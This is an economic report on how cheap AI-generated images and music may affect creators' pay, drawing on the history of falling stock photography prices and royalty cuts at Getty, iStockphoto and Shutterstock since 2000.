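# How Cheap Generated Images and Music Affect Creators' Pay and Work, with Stock Photography as a Precedent

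## How creators are paid and how cheap content can change their income

Image and music generators are AI models that produce a picture or a song from an input such as a text prompt, another picture or a recording. Their output is called generated content, while human-made content is work that no generator produced, even if its maker used digital tools. Image generators good enough for commercial use reached the public in 2022, and music generators followed. Photographers, illustrators, designers and musicians have since had to compete with generated content that costs a few cents per piece.

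Creative work has suddenly become cheap before. Stock photographs are ready-made pictures that many buyers can license, unlike pictures commissioned by one buyer. Their prices collapsed after 2000 with the arrival of microstock, the online sale of very cheap pictures by both amateurs and professionals. Image generators played no part in that collapse, so stock photography is a long record of what happens to creators when prices fall for other reasons.

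### What a generated image or song costs

In October 2026, Google listed a price of 3.4 cents for a 1,024 by 1,024 pixel image from its Nano Banana 2.1 model. A 4,096 by 4,096 pixel image cost 11.3 cents, and customers who sent their requests in batches paid half. Nano Banana Pro cost 13.4 cents per image, or 24 cents at the largest size. In November 2026, OpenAI listed a price of $30 per million tokens of image output, rather than a price per image. Tokens are the units OpenAI uses to measure model usage, and the number per image depends on the image's size and quality.

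A full song from Google's Lyria 3.5 costs 8 cents. Suno, a popular music generator, sells subscriptions instead. In June 2026 its Pro plan cost $8 a month with annual billing and covered up to 500 songs, or 1.6 cents a song for a subscriber who used the whole allowance. The $24 Premier plan covered 2,000 songs, at 1.2 cents each. Free users got ten songs a day but had no right to use them commercially.

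These prices are all per attempt. Someone who keeps one of every twenty small Nano Banana 2.1 pictures pays 67 cents for each picture kept, and the time spent choosing may well cost more than that.

The tools now do more than turn one prompt into one picture. Google advertises Nano Banana 2.1 for revising a picture over several turns of conversation, keeping a character the same from picture to picture and rendering text accurately. OpenAI's *GPT-Image-2.5 Flare*, a model page from September 2026, describes a generator that accepts pictures as well as text and offers a range of quality settings. In music, Google's *Generate music with Lyria 3* explains how to produce structured songs a couple of minutes long. Shulman (2026), who runs Suno, writes in *Introducing v6* that users of its newest models can change a single word of a lyric, give the chorus to a gospel choir without changing the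 rest of the song, or start from a voice memo, an image or a video. These are sellers' descriptions of their own products, but the editing functions matter for creators' work because much of what clients pay people for is changing a piece to suit the client.

### Four ways of earning

A staff designer at an advertising agency or games studio earns a salary, not a fee for each picture. The employer sets the salary within the limits of the labour market and any union contract. Generated content affects these designers through the employer's decisions about how many of them to keep, what to pay them and how much work to expect from each.

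Freelance illustrators and composers of advertising music mostly work on commission, meaning that a client orders a piece for a fee the two agree on beforehand. On freelance platforms, the client often names a budget and freelancers bid for the job. Creators help set the price of commissioned work, but a client who can get something passable for a few cents can bargain harder.

With a licence royalty, by contrast, the creator earns money by selling permission to use a work that already exists. Creators usually sell through an agency or a stock library, where they are known as contributors. The price of a rights-managed licence depends on the use, including its size, place, duration and territory, so a picture on billboards across a continent costs far more than the same picture in a local newsletter. A royalty-free licence allows many uses for one payment. Despite the name, the photographer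 still receives a royalty on the sale. Many libraries sell royalty-free licences by subscription, with a set number of images a month.

Contributors to a large library usually control neither the price of their work nor the creator's share, the percentage of the buyer's payment that they receive. *Generative AI in Equilibrium* (Goldberg and Lam, 2025) studies a marketplace that charges the same price for every image and pays the contributor 33% of the net price. In its example, a buyer on a $30 monthly plan with ten images pays $3 for each, and the contributor gets about $1. For that $3 the buyer could generate 89 small pictures with Nano Banana 2.1. Goldberg and Lam doubt that many of this marketplace's customers make their own pictures, because the platform mainly offers reputable sourcing and clear copyright. Contributors there cannot cut their prices to compete with a cheaper rival, so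 competition affects how often their pictures sell.

Recorded musicians also earn a share of a royalty pool, which is the money a streaming service divides among rights holders. The service usually divides it by each holder's share of streams, so nobody sets a price for a single stream.

### An identity for average income

For licence sales, five quantities determine what the average creator earns:

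*average income per human creator = price × quantity sold × human-made fraction × creator's share ÷ number of human creators*

This is an accounting identity, so it is true by definition, whatever caused the numbers to change. The quantity covers everything the market sells, including generated content, and the human-made fraction is the share of those sales that comes from work people made without a generator. If human-made and generated work sell at different prices, the fraction must be measured as a share of buyers' spending. The following invented example contains no generated content.

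| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Licences sold | 1,000 | 30,000 |
| Price per licence | $100 | $5 |
| Buyers' spending | $100,000 | $150,000 |
| Human-made fraction | 100% | 100% |
| Creator's share | 50% | 20% |
| Total paid to photographers | $50,000 | $30,000 |
| Number of photographers | 100 | 1,000 |
| Average income | $500 | $30 |

Buyers spend 50% more, but the average photographer earns 94% less. Sales grew by more than enough to make up for the price cut, so the price cut does not explain the drop in income. With the old share and the old number of photographers, average income would have risen to $750. The cut in the creator's share reduces that to $300, and dividing the money among ten times as many people reduces it to $30. The average also combines professionals who used to make $500 and have lost nearly all of it with amateurs who used to sell nothing and now make $30.

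Price elasticity is the percentage by which the quantity sold rises when the price falls by one percent. In the example, the price fell to a twentieth of its original level. If sales had risen twentyfold, to 20,000 licences, spending would have stayed at $100,000 and the elasticity would have been one. Sales rose thirtyfold, so the elasticity was somewhat above one and spending grew. If buyers had bought only 10,000 licences, spending would have halved.

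Optimists about automation rely on buyers responding to lower prices by buying more. In their review *AI and jobs* (2025), del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues conclude that lower prices can raise employment when buyers buy much more, but that a technology which easily substitutes for workers can shift employment away from people. The identity implies that creators benefit in the first case only if the extra purchases are of human-made work, the library passes the money on to the creators, and the money isn't spread over too many of them. On the last condition, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues warn that technology can lower wages by putting expert skills within reach of more people, which increases the number who qualify for the work.

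### Substitution, market expansion and crowding out

Suppose the library in the example, which sells 30,000 licences at $5, starts accepting generated images. Total sales rise to 40,000, of which 16,000 are of generated images, so human-made sales fall to 24,000. The 6,000 lost sales are substitution, meaning that buyers chose generated images over human-made ones they would otherwise have bought. The other 10,000 generated sales are market expansion, purchases that would not have happened at the old price or with the old selection. If the library published only its total sales, it would report growth of a third, even though the human-made share had fallen from 100% to 60% and average income from $30 to $24.

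A library's sales of generated content don't include every case where generated work replaces licensed work. For example, a blogger who licensed a header picture last year but generates one at home this year simply buys less from the library.

Crowding out occurs when creators respond to generated content in their market by producing less or leaving. It can make average income look healthy because the creators who lost most are no longer counted. If 300 of the 1,000 photographers give up and the remaining 700 share the same 24,000 sales, average income rises to about $34, which is more than before the library admitted generated images. Some who leave may also earn more than before, such as photographers who switch to selling generated images and are no longer counted as human creators.

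*Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* tests for this effect on Pixiv, a large site for anime- and manga-style art, among artists who did not adopt AI as their main tool. After a prominent image generator launched, illustrators uploaded significantly fewer posts. Comic artists cut back less, which the paper attributes to the need for a closely matching style across a sequence of drawings. Illustrations also received fewer bookmarks, a measure of viewers' attention. Uploads and bookmarks don't measure income, but an artist who finds clients through the site depends on both. Comic artists may not stay protected, because Google now advertises the ability to keep a character the same across pictures.

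### Difference-in-differences

The figure of 6,000 substituted sales is correct only if human-made sales would otherwise have stayed at 30,000, but sales in real markets change even without generators. Many of the better studies of generators therefore use difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in an unaffected one over the same period.

A hypothetical stock library starts admitting generated images of landscapes but refuses those of branded products. Before the change, each category sells 1,000 licences a month for human-made images. A year later, landscapes sell 800 a month and branded products 950. Branded products lost 50 sales even though that category had no generated images, perhaps because advertisers had less to spend, and landscapes would presumably have lost 50 anyway. The estimated effect of admitting generated images is therefore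 (800 − 1,000) − (950 − 1,000) = −150, or 150 fewer sales a month. Goldberg and Lam's study uses this kind of comparison, with branded subjects as the unaffected group.

*MSE-Optimal Difference-in-Differences Estimator (2026)* lists three assumptions behind the basic difference-in-differences method: parallel trends, no anticipation and no spillover. Each of these assumptions can fail in a market for pictures.

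The parallel trends assumption is that both groups' sales would have changed by the same amount without the generator. If landscapes would have lost 120 sales anyway, say because phone cameras had improved, then the generator caused a loss of 80, and the estimate of 150 is nearly double the true effect. Researchers can't observe what would have happened without the generator, so they check whether the groups' sales moved together beforehand. According to *Identifying Treatment and Spillover Effects with Control-Based and Forecast-Based Counterfactuals (2026)*, the assumption is more credible when the groups had moved together and when the same outside shocks hit both.

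Anticipation can bias estimates of a change's effect when people act on the news before the change happens. The marketplace that Goldberg and Lam study announced in December 2022 that it would admit generated images, but didn't put the policy into effect until six months later, so photographers had time to leave beforehand. Counting those six months as part of the period before the change would set the starting level too low, because it had already dropped, and would make the effect look too small. Goldberg and Lam therefore estimate one effect for the first six months after the announcement and another for the time since.

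Spillovers are probably the hardest to rule out online, where buyers and sellers can change category quickly. Suppose branded products lost 50 sales, 30 of them because buyers settled for a generated landscape instead. Without the generator, branded products would have lost only 20 sales, so the true effect on landscapes is 180 and the estimate is too low. Suppose instead that landscape photographers moved into branded products and made 30 extra sales there. Without that move, branded products would have lost 80 sales, so the true effect is 120 and the estimate is too high. *Difference-in-Differences in the Presence of Unknown Interference (2025)* shows formally that researchers who know the spillover's direction can at least treat their estimate as a lower or an upper bound.

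In *Hiding From Generative AI*, Lin (2024) studied DeviantArt, an online art platform that introduced its own image generator on 11 November 2022. On the same day, artworks on the platform began entering AI training data by default. Digital artists who did not use AI then published 21% fewer works, relative to artists who make physical crafts. Some may have cut back because they saw no point in competing with the generator, and others to keep their work out of the training data. The 21% figure does not separate these two reasons.

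## How stock photo prices fell after 2000

In the 1990s, a business usually paid hundreds of dollars for a stock photograph. By 2013, most downloads cost little more than a dollar. Established agencies held or raised their prices until at least 2006, so the initial fall in the average price came from buyers moving to cheaper kinds of licence.

Much of the evidence comes from Jim Pickerell, a stock photographer whose newsletter, Selling Stock, followed the finances of Getty Images, long the industry's largest agency. Getty published detailed quarterly sales until the end of 2007, and most figures for later years are Pickerell's estimates.

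### Rights-managed licences and royalty-free discs

Agencies could charge a lot for a rights-managed licence because hiring a photographer usually cost more. *Stock Photography's Historic Earnings Decline For Creators* (Pickerell, 2020) reprints prices from a guide Pickerell published in 1989. Licensing a picture for a full-page magazine advertisement cost $2,750 if the magazine's circulation was above three million, and $660 if it was under 20,000. The guide's 2001 edition listed prices 10% to 15% higher. Many small buyers could afford neither a licence nor a photographer and went without pictures, according to *Stock Photography* (Pickerell, 2015).

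Some of those buyers began using royalty-free discs in the early 1990s. A publisher put about 300 small picture files on a CD-ROM and sold it for around $300, or about a dollar a picture, although most buyers found only a few on each disc that suited their projects. The publisher didn't have to negotiate each use, and could sell the same disc to many people. The files were too small for major advertising, so at first discs took little business from rights-managed licences.

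In the late 1990s, agencies began selling royalty-free pictures one at a time online. Keyword searches replaced expensive printed catalogues and downloads replaced the post, but agencies did not pass the savings on to buyers. A single picture online often cost nearly as much as a whole disc of pictures had. Getty's average royalty-free price rose from $107 in the third quarter of 2002 to a peak of $256 in early 2006, while its rights-managed average stayed near $550, according to Pickerell's *Getty Historic Numbers 2002 Thru 2007* (2008). Average prices also rose at Getty's main rival, Corbis, by 9% in a year to $271 for rights-managed pictures and by about 17% to $208 for royalty-free ones, according to Selling Stock's *Volumes, Prices, Revenue Up At Corbis* (2006).

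### Microstock and subscriptions

O'Reilly's *Understanding the Microstock Revolution* dates the first microstock library, iStockphoto, to April 2000. The site began as a place for graphic designers to share pictures left over from their projects. Some designers contributed many pictures and downloaded few, while others did the reverse, so the site began charging a small fee per download and paying part of it to the contributor. In 2006, a picture there cost $1 to $15, depending on file size.

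Pickerell connects the rise of microstock to Getty's price increases, which left many designers unable to afford the royalty-free pictures they had been using. He says the increases began around 2001, after iStockphoto had opened, so they help explain why buyers moved to the site but not why it was started.

A microstock site could sell a picture for a dollar because it spent very little on each one. Traditional agencies edited their collections closely, and Getty often sent art directors to work with photographers on location. Microstock contributors paid for their own shoots, wrote the keywords and uploaded the files, and sales needed no staff. Storing another picture cost almost nothing, so a site could accept many that would rarely sell.

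Digital cameras brought in the people who supplied these pictures, and at one point iStockphoto reported more than 100,000 contributors. Its rival Shutterstock wrote in its 2012 prospectus that technology had reduced the cost and effort of creating and licensing images. In *Decline In Return-Per-Image*, Pickerell (2013) disagrees about professionals, writing that they now had to correct colours and write keywords themselves, often spending four or five hours on this for every hour of shooting, and that they replaced their equipment more often. Both accounts can be right, because a hobbyist who already owns a camera and enjoys using it doesn't need a price that covers those hours.

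When low prices drive photographers out of a stock library, the supply of pictures shrinks little, so prices are less likely to recover than in most markets. Pickerell notes that many amateurs lost interest once they discovered how much work selling pictures involved, but the pictures they had already uploaded kept competing with everyone else's.

Shutterstock opened in 2003 with 30,000 images and sold subscriptions. Subscribers pay nothing extra for each download within their plan's limits, so they download pictures they may never use. Shutterstock (2013) reported revenue of $2.05 per paid download in 2011 and $2.23 in 2012. Pickerell (2014), in *Growth In Number Of Images Licensed*, puts the subscription price alone at about $1.25 per download. A small number of more expensive single-image sales raised Shutterstock's average. Because some downloads went unused, the price per picture used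 was higher than the price per download, but nobody knows by how much.

Many of Shutterstock's customers were very small. The average customer spent about $219 there in all of 2011, according to Selling Stock's *Shutterstock Raises $76.5 Million in IPO* (2012). That was less than Getty's average price for one royalty-free picture in 2006.

Free libraries cut the price to zero. Some photographers mainly want people to see their pictures, and free pictures may reach more people. In *No Bottom Line Pricing* (2020), Pickerell expected most further growth in picture use to come from free pictures, and a reader replying to the article named the free sites Pexels and Unsplash as the future of stock. Since 2014, Getty had let people embed some of its pictures for free in non-commercial web pages, provided the files stayed on Getty's servers.

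### Getty's purchase of iStockphoto and the end of rights-managed licensing

In February 2006, Getty bought iStockphoto for $50 million in cash. Pickerell believes iStockphoto's revenue the year before was around $6 million, in which case Getty paid about eight times annual sales. Getty reported in its *Form 10-K* for 2006, its annual report to US regulators, that microstock had brought in many small and home offices that Getty believed had not licensed pictures before, but had also reduced the number of traditional creative licences Getty sold that year.

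Getty's chief executive, Jonathan Klein, told investors that it would be "wrong-headed" to slow iStockphoto's promotion artificially (quoted in Hawk, *Getty Images’ Fourth Quarter Earinings Conference Call Update*). He expected every customer to use microstock eventually, but thought it would be some time before it made up even 10% of Getty's business (Pickerell, *Getty Reports 2006 Results*, 2007). The following year, iStockphoto brought in $72 million, or 8% of Getty's $858 million in revenue. It sold 17.75 million downloads at about $4 each, while Getty's main creative collection sold fewer than two million licences.

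iStockphoto then repeated Getty's earlier pattern. It raised its prices year after year, and Pickerell thinks its revenue had reached $350 million to $375 million by 2010. Buyers could find many of the same pictures more cheaply at Shutterstock, and a cut in royalties angered contributors, many of whom were also customers. By his estimates, iStockphoto's revenue had dropped to about $220 million by 2014, while Shutterstock's had risen from about $80 million to $328 million.

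Getty tried to keep prices in its main collection near their 2006 level, even as buyers looked for savings during the 2008 recession. It lost customers to microstock and eventually cut its prices. It also extended Premium Access, a scheme that let customers use as many pictures as they needed for an agreed annual sum. Pickerell found licences for as little as 11 cents in one photographer's records. As with Shutterstock's subscriptions, such a licence may be for a picture that the customer downloaded but never used.

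Rights-managed licences also became awkward for buyers. An art director in the 1990s knew where a picture would appear and how many copies the printer would run. Pickerell argued in *Time To Retire RM Pricing* (2014) that a licence for one specified use had become a risk because clients were constantly reusing their material in new formats. Getty stopped offering rights-managed licences for creative images at the start of 2020, having announced the change in 2019. Photographers had to convert their pictures to royalty-free or withdraw them.

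### What buyers paid for a licence

Pickerell's industry-wide estimates for 2013 show how far buyers had moved to the cheaper licences. "Midstock" is his name for royalty-free pictures priced between microstock and traditional agencies' pictures. The last two columns are calculated from his estimates, using the midpoint where he gives a price range.

| Type of licence | Downloads in 2013 | Average price | Share of downloads | Share of spending |
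|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rights-managed | 1.3 million | $298 | 1% | 27% |
| Traditional royalty-free | 3 million | $133 | 2% | 28% |
| Midstock | 5 million | $35–45 | 3% | 14% |
| Microstock | 44 million | $6–7 | 24% | 20% |
| Subscription | 130 million | $1.25 | 71% | 11% |

The average price across all licence types was about $8. Subscriptions supplied most of the pictures, but buyers still spent more than half of their money on the two traditional licences. Prices for cheap licences were rising, with Shutterstock's revenue per download going from $1.89 in late 2010 to $2.30 in late 2012, according to Selling Stock's *Shutterstock Has 41% Growth In 2012*. An industry's average price can therefore fall while its cheapest sellers raise their prices.

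These are rough estimates. Two months earlier, Pickerell had put rights-managed sales at 2 million and traditional royalty-free sales at 4.5 million. He took the prices for those two types from the records of a few large Getty contributors, which he describes in *Things To Consider When Licensing Images As RM* (2014). Compared with Getty's published averages for 2006, they imply a fall from about $540 to $299 for rights-managed licences and from about $240 to $133 for royalty-free ones. However, Getty's website gave higher averages, of $550 to $650 for rights-managed licences and $175 to $225 for royalty-free ones, according to Pickerell's *Average RM and RF Prices At Getty* (2014). If the website's figures were right, Getty's rights-managed prices had not fallen by 2013.

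Averages are also a poor guide to a typical sale. In the contributors' records, 3.7% of rights-managed licences sold for more than $1,000 and brought in 43% of the revenue, while at least a quarter of Getty's rights-managed licences sold for under $25. By 2017, more than half of the Getty licences that Pickerell examined sold for less than $10. He gives that year's average as $29, but his own price breakdown implies an average of about $62.

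### Return per image at Getty

Pickerell's best-known series measures return per image, a collection's yearly revenue divided by the number of images in it. In *Return Per Image At Getty*, Pickerell (2006) counted the pictures in Getty's main creative collection by searching for horizontal, vertical, panoramic and square ones, then divided the previous four quarters' revenue by that count. In the table below, revenue is the number of images multiplied by the return per image.

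| Year | Images in the collection | Return per image | Implied revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 535,614 | $732.87 | $393 million |
| 2004 | 686,507 | $659.25 | $453 million |
| 2005 | 1,155,511 | $464.13 | $536 million |
| 2006 | 1,761,214 | $327.00 | $576 million |
| 2007 | 2,138,919 | $298.57 | $639 million |
| 2013 | 7,057,125 | $42.54 | $300 million |

Between 2003 and 2007, Getty's revenue rose by 63% but its collection quadrupled, so revenue per image fell by 59%. Between 2007 and 2013, the collection more than tripled again and revenue fell by over half, so revenue per image fell by 86%. If revenue had stayed at its 2007 level of $639 million, the growth of the collection alone would have reduced revenue per image to about $90.

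Much of the growth before 2007 came from price rises and from buying other agencies. Pickerell notes that the number of licences Getty sold barely changed between acquisitions. The table may also overstate the growth, because the rows before 2007 appear to exclude sales of royalty-free discs and subscriptions, which the 2007 row includes. Adding these sales to 2003 raises that year's revenue to about $422 million and reduces the growth to about 50%, the figure Pickerell (2007) gives in *New Business Model*.

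Pickerell's 2013 article also gives 2007 revenue as $561 million, although its table implies $639 million. The lower figure covers calendar 2007 and excludes iStockphoto. The higher one covers the four quarters to mid-2007 and includes iStockphoto's sales, even though the image count excludes iStockphoto's pictures. Without iStockphoto, revenue fell 10%, from a peak of $621 million in 2006 to $561 million in 2007, so the decline began before the 2008 recession.

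The 2013 row rests on several assumptions. Getty was privately owned by then, and Pickerell took the revenue figure of roughly $300 million from its debt investors. He assumed that rights-managed and royalty-free licences each brought in half, and that every picture carried one keyword for its shape. In *Return Per Image* (2012), he had estimated revenue of $210 million and a return of $36.90 per picture. Goldman Sachs had forecast revenue of $348 million for 2012, according to Selling Stock's *Stock Photo Market Statistics*. Dividing those last two revenue figures by the number of pictures in the 2013 collection gives returns of $30 and $49 per picture, so on any of these estimates the return fell by more than 80% after 2007.

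Pickerell makes a larger error in interpreting the result. He writes that Getty would need to license 17.23 images in 2013 to earn what one licence had earned in 2003. But 17.23 is the ratio between the returns per image in those two years, and a picture may sell several times in a year or never. Return per image equals the average licence price multiplied by the number of licences sold per image, and price fell by a very different amount from the number of licences per image.

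In 2006, Getty sold about 1.66 million licences from a collection of 1.76 million pictures, or 0.94 per picture, at an average price of roughly $350, excluding discs and iStockphoto. For 2013, Pickerell puts sales at 1 million to 1.6 million licences, or 0.14 to 0.23 per picture. With revenue of $300 million, that implies an average price between $185 and $300. Even at the low end of that range, the average price had nearly halved since 2006, while sales per picture had fallen by at least three quarters. The growth of the collection therefore reduced the average picture's earnings more than the fall in prices did.

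Even that average may mislead a working photographer. In a comment on the 2007 article, the photographer Don Farrall objected that old pictures accumulate in a collection and lower the return regardless of how new work sells. Farrall had more than 2,000 pictures at Getty, and the newest quarter earned most of the money. Farrall's return on pictures from the last three years had stayed "surprisingly steady". Farrall was only one successful contributor, but the objection applies to the whole series, because a library that deleted its unsold pictures would report a higher return without paying anyone more.

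### Whether total spending grew

Most stock agencies are private companies, so the size of the market is uncertain. Glückler and Panitz (2013) made the largest attempt to measure it in *Survey of the Global Stock Image Market 2012*. They contacted 2,439 firms, received 250 replies and estimated 2011 revenue at $2.88 billion, according to Pickerell's *Survey Results* (2013). Pickerell's own estimate for that year, repeated in *Top 5 Industry Leaders* (2014), was $1.52 billion for still pictures and about $400 million for video. These estimates differ by almost $1 billion, so we can't tell from them whether the market grew modestly. Pickerell judged that industry revenue had hardly grown in the decade to 2013.

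Company figures point to some growth among the largest sellers. Getty's main creative collection, iStockphoto and Shutterstock together took in about $663 million in 2007. That total includes $30 million for Shutterstock, a figure from 24/7 Wall St.'s *Shutterstock IPO Filing Taking Aim at Getty Images Corbis* (2012). Pickerell's later estimates, for 2013 for the main collection and 2014 for the other two, add up to about $850 million. This is 28% more before adjusting for inflation, and some of the increase must have come from smaller agencies. Pickerell thinks most of Shutterstock's growth after 2010 came at Getty's expense.

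The number of buyers grew. Shutterstock had 550,000 paying customers in 2011 and nearly a million by April 2014. But many established customers had fixed budgets. Paul Melcher, commenting on Pickerell's 2020 history, wrote that publications needed far more pictures once they had websites but had no more money for them. Buyers who spend the same amount whatever the price have a price elasticity of one. If total industry spending was roughly flat, overall elasticity was also close to one, although the spread of the web and the recession changed demand at the same time.

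Revenue figures also exclude pictures that people took from free sites, copied without permission or made for themselves. That last group can be large, as video shows. Pickerell estimates that revenue from stock footage less than doubled between 2000 and 2013, even though online video grew enormously and the price of a clip fell only modestly. He attributes this to better equipment, which let people shoot what they needed or find someone to shoot it for almost nothing.

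## What falling prices did to stock photographers

Stock photographers' royalties per sale fell further than prices did, because agencies also cut the photographer's share. In the 1990s a photographer usually received half of what the buyer paid. By 2020 many agencies paid 15% to 20%, and far more people were dividing the money.

### The creator's share

According to Pickerell, some agencies once paid photographers 60% or even 70% and still made a good profit. The 20% rate began with the royalty-free discs of the early 1990s. Each sale of a $300 disc of 300 pictures earned photographers 20 cents per picture, whichever pictures the buyer used. Pickerell attributes the low rate to the cost of printing and posting catalogues. Paul Melcher, replying to the article, says the publishers had paid for models, locations and lighting and took a bigger share in return. Microstock sites paid for neither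 catalogues nor shoots, but 20% remained a normal royalty-free rate.

iStockphoto went lower. In 2010 it announced rates of 15% to 20% for most contributors and 25% to 45% for those who sold their work only through iStockphoto, as Selling Stock's *Revolution At iStockphotos* sets out. A contributor's rate within each range now depended on sales in a single year. Kelly Thompson, the site's chief operating officer, wrote that iStockphoto became less profitable as it succeeded and that this was "simply unsustainable" (quoted in *Getty Images and iStockphoto* (2012)). Presumably the problem was that contributors moved up to higher rates as their sales accumulated. Thompson conceded that about a quarter of the exclusive contributors, some 1,800 people, would drop to a lower rate, according to Selling Stock's *iStock Revolution*.

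Pickerell says agencies made the cuts because they had competed for customers who would pay very little, then found that half of a very low price didn't cover their costs. A study published by the French Ministry of Culture (2007) attributes the cuts to photographers' loss of bargaining power as Getty, Corbis and Jupiter came to dominate the market. The two explanations fit together, since an agency with thin margins can pay photographers less only if they have nowhere better to sell their pictures.

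At Getty, lower prices and a smaller share for photographers combined to reduce royalties. The average rights-managed licence cost $536 in 2006, and Pickerell assumes that the photographer received half, or $268. In the first nine months of 2020, one major contributor's licences averaged $21.06, of which the contributor received 20%, or $4.21. A 50% share would have been $10.53, so most of the fall came from the lower price, and the smaller share reduced the remaining royalty by 60%. The comparison is rough because the 2006 figure is an average for a whole collection, while the 2020 figure covers one contributor, whose rights-managed pictures had just become royalty-free.

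### Subscription royalties and Shutterstock's 2020 scale

Until June 2020, Shutterstock paid contributors a flat fee for each subscription download. New contributors received $0.25, and those with lifetime earnings above $10,000 received $0.38, according to the photography news site Inside Imaging. For small and medium pictures sold outside subscriptions, contributors received $0.81 to $1.24. Because the fee per subscription download was fixed, contributors' share of a subscriber's payment depended on how many pictures the subscriber downloaded. A customer who paid $199 for 750 pictures and downloaded 200 generated $50 to $76 in royalties, or 25% to 38% of the payment. If the customer downloaded all 750, royalties were $188 to $285, so Shutterstock kept almost nothing or lost money.

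The new scale replaced the flat fee with a percentage that starts at 15% and rises to 40% for contributors who sell more than 25,000 licences in a year. Shutterstock applies the percentage to what each picture would cost a customer who used the plan's whole allowance. The table applies it to the plan prices in *Shutterstock Reduces Royalty Rates Dramatically* (Pickerell, 2020) and includes the $0.10 minimum that Shutterstock agreed to pay on the two larger plans.

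| Plan | Price per picture at full use | Royalty at 15% | Royalty at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 750 pictures for $199 | $0.27 | $0.10 (minimum) | $0.11 |
| 350 pictures for $169 | $0.48 | $0.10 (minimum) | $0.19 |
| 50 pictures for $99 | $1.98 | $0.30 | $0.79 |

On the largest plan, a contributor's level hardly affects the royalty, and even the top level pays less than half of what a beginner used to get. But on the smallest plan, the royalty can be higher than the old flat fee. A customer who downloads 200 of an allowed 750 pictures now generates about $20 in royalties, and Shutterstock benefits from the 550 unused downloads. Soon after the change, contributors reported payments of $0.10 where they had typically received $0.20 to $0.38, according to Inside Imaging.

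Every contributor also returns to 15% on 1 January. PetaPixel's *Shutterstock Unveiled a New Royalty Structure, and Photographers are Furious* (2020) called this the contentious part, because long-standing contributors lost the rate they had built up. The reset costs small sellers more than large ones. Pickerell estimates that the average contributor gets about 188 downloads a year, enough to reach 20% in July and average around 17% over the year. A photographer with 1,300 downloads a month would be back at 35% before the end of February. Shutterstock had been paying out 28% of its revenue, and Pickerell expected most contributors to lose 23% to 42% of their income on the same number of downloads.

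### How earnings were distributed

*In Defense Of Getty* (Pickerell, 2019) estimated that more than 650,000 people had contributed to Shutterstock, and that on average they had slightly under 400 items each and earned about $250 a year. By comparison, Grant Faint, a photographer who commented on the article, was the 564th to sign with The Image Bank, a traditional agency, in 1985.

The estimate implies total royalties of about $163 million a year, close to the $182 million that Pickerell reports for 2019. By 2020, however, he counted more than a million contributors, which would lower the average to about $180 per contributor. Both counts include musicians, designers and videographers, and probably many people who uploaded a few pictures years ago and then stopped.

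Some people could still make a living with such an average. If 1% of the 650,000 had received half the money, those 6,500 people would have averaged $12,500 a year and everyone else $126. The real distribution was certainly very uneven. In 2013, Pickerell listed 100 contributors with more than 17,000 pictures each. By 2020 the largest, Rawpixel, had more than a million. At Shutterstock's average royalty of 52 cents per item a year, a collection that size would earn about $520,000 a year, but Rawpixel is an organisation with production costs. At iStockphoto in 2010, only about 10,000 of 90,000 contributors had sold enough to qualify for an exclusive contract.

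Individual records give a better idea of what a serious photographer could earn. One of Pickerell's contacts had about 2,000 pictures at Shutterstock and made almost $2,700 in 2019. Another had more than 12,000 and made about $1,000 a month, or roughly a dollar per picture a year. Each picture had cost about $15 to produce, so earning that back from Shutterstock alone would have taken about 15 years. This photographer also sold the same pictures through several other distributors, but had decided that making new ones no longer paid.

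Photographers who had been with Getty since before 2006 did worse relative to their starting point. Most of those Pickerell had talked to by 2020 were earning a tenth or less of their 2006 income, despite having added many pictures. Pickerell knew these photographers, and his newsletter may attract those with the most to complain about. By contrast, Stock Performer, a company that tracks sales for contributors, reported in *Is AI Killing the Stock Industry* that its customers' average revenue from iStockphoto had risen since 2017, with an extra lift during the pandemic, and that their average revenue from Adobe Stock had also grown steadily. People who pay for sales analysis are likely to be among the more committed sellers, and the data exclude those who had already given up.

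### How photographers responded

The obvious response to earning less from each picture was to produce more. *The Rise of Crowdsourcing* (Howe, 2006) profiles Mark Harmel, a photographer who made about $69,000 from 100 stock pictures in 2000 and $59,000 from more than 1,000 in 2005. His income per picture fell from about $690 to less than $59. The extra pictures slowed his loss of income, but they also added to the surplus that all photographers faced.

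Harmel then moved the business towards assignments, telling Howe that professional stock photography did not have much of a future. Thomas Wear, commenting on Pickerell's 2019 article, saw the shift to assignments as a return to normal. Assignments had paid the bills for most of the history of photography, and assignment photographers had once hated stock for taking their jobs. Photographers on assignment can refuse a price that doesn't cover their costs, but Pickerell notes that they often can't find enough clients willing to pay one that does, which is why many had started shooting stock between jobs.

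Taking better pictures protected photographers from falling prices less than they might have hoped. Pickerell thought most customers needed only a reasonably good picture that made their point. Sabine Pallaske, another commenter, said companies had moved picture buying from creative staff to central purchasing departments, which bought photographs much as they bought pencils.

Specialists had better prospects when clients needed pictures that a stock library couldn't supply, such as photos of their own wedding. US government forecasters expected demand for wedding and portrait photographers to hold up. According to NANPA's *The State of Photography as a Career* (2018), an article from a nature photographers' association, they also saw openings in aerial photography with drones and for photographers who could shoot video or write the accompanying story. Stock video still sold for higher prices,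 though Wear warned that the equipment and training might cost too much for many still photographers.

Other photographers left their platforms or withdrew pictures from them. Yvette Cardozo's monthly sales at Getty had dropped over about a decade from nearly $1,000 to barely enough to reach the $50 minimum for a payout. When Getty ended rights-managed licensing, all but 179 of Cardozo's 2,400 pictures disappeared from the site, and Cardozo ended the contract. Richard Wareham withdrew pictures that would have earned less than $20 a year and put them on Picfair, a site where photographers set their own prices. One sale there brought in as much as four years of expected sales on the old platform.

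After Shutterstock cut royalties in 2020, contributors started petitions, called for a boycott and discussed forming a union. Pickerell doubted that withdrawing pictures would affect the company much, and pointed out that photographers would lose income from work they had already done. Photographers who wanted to leave would lose less income if they kept their existing pictures on sale and stopped producing new ones.

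### Photographers in US employment data

The collapse in stock earnings is hard to find in official statistics. The table gives employment and average pay from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, 2002* and later editions.

| Survey | Employed photographers | Mean hourly pay |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 63,140 | $13.85 |
| May 2004 | 54,400 | $15.00 |
| May 2007 | 62,370 | $16.35 |
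| May 2008 | 61,670 | $17.14 |
| May 2011 | 54,410 | $17.59 |
| May 2019 | 50,620 | $21.85 |
| May 2021 | 38,420 | $23.18 |
| May 2022 | 47,380 | $24.14 |

Employment fell by a fifth between 2002 and 2019. The pandemic then caused a further drop, followed by a partial recovery. Median pay rose 67%, from $11.56 an hour in 2002 to $19.31 in 2022. Consumer prices rose a little over 60% in the same period, so the typical employee's pay roughly kept up with inflation.

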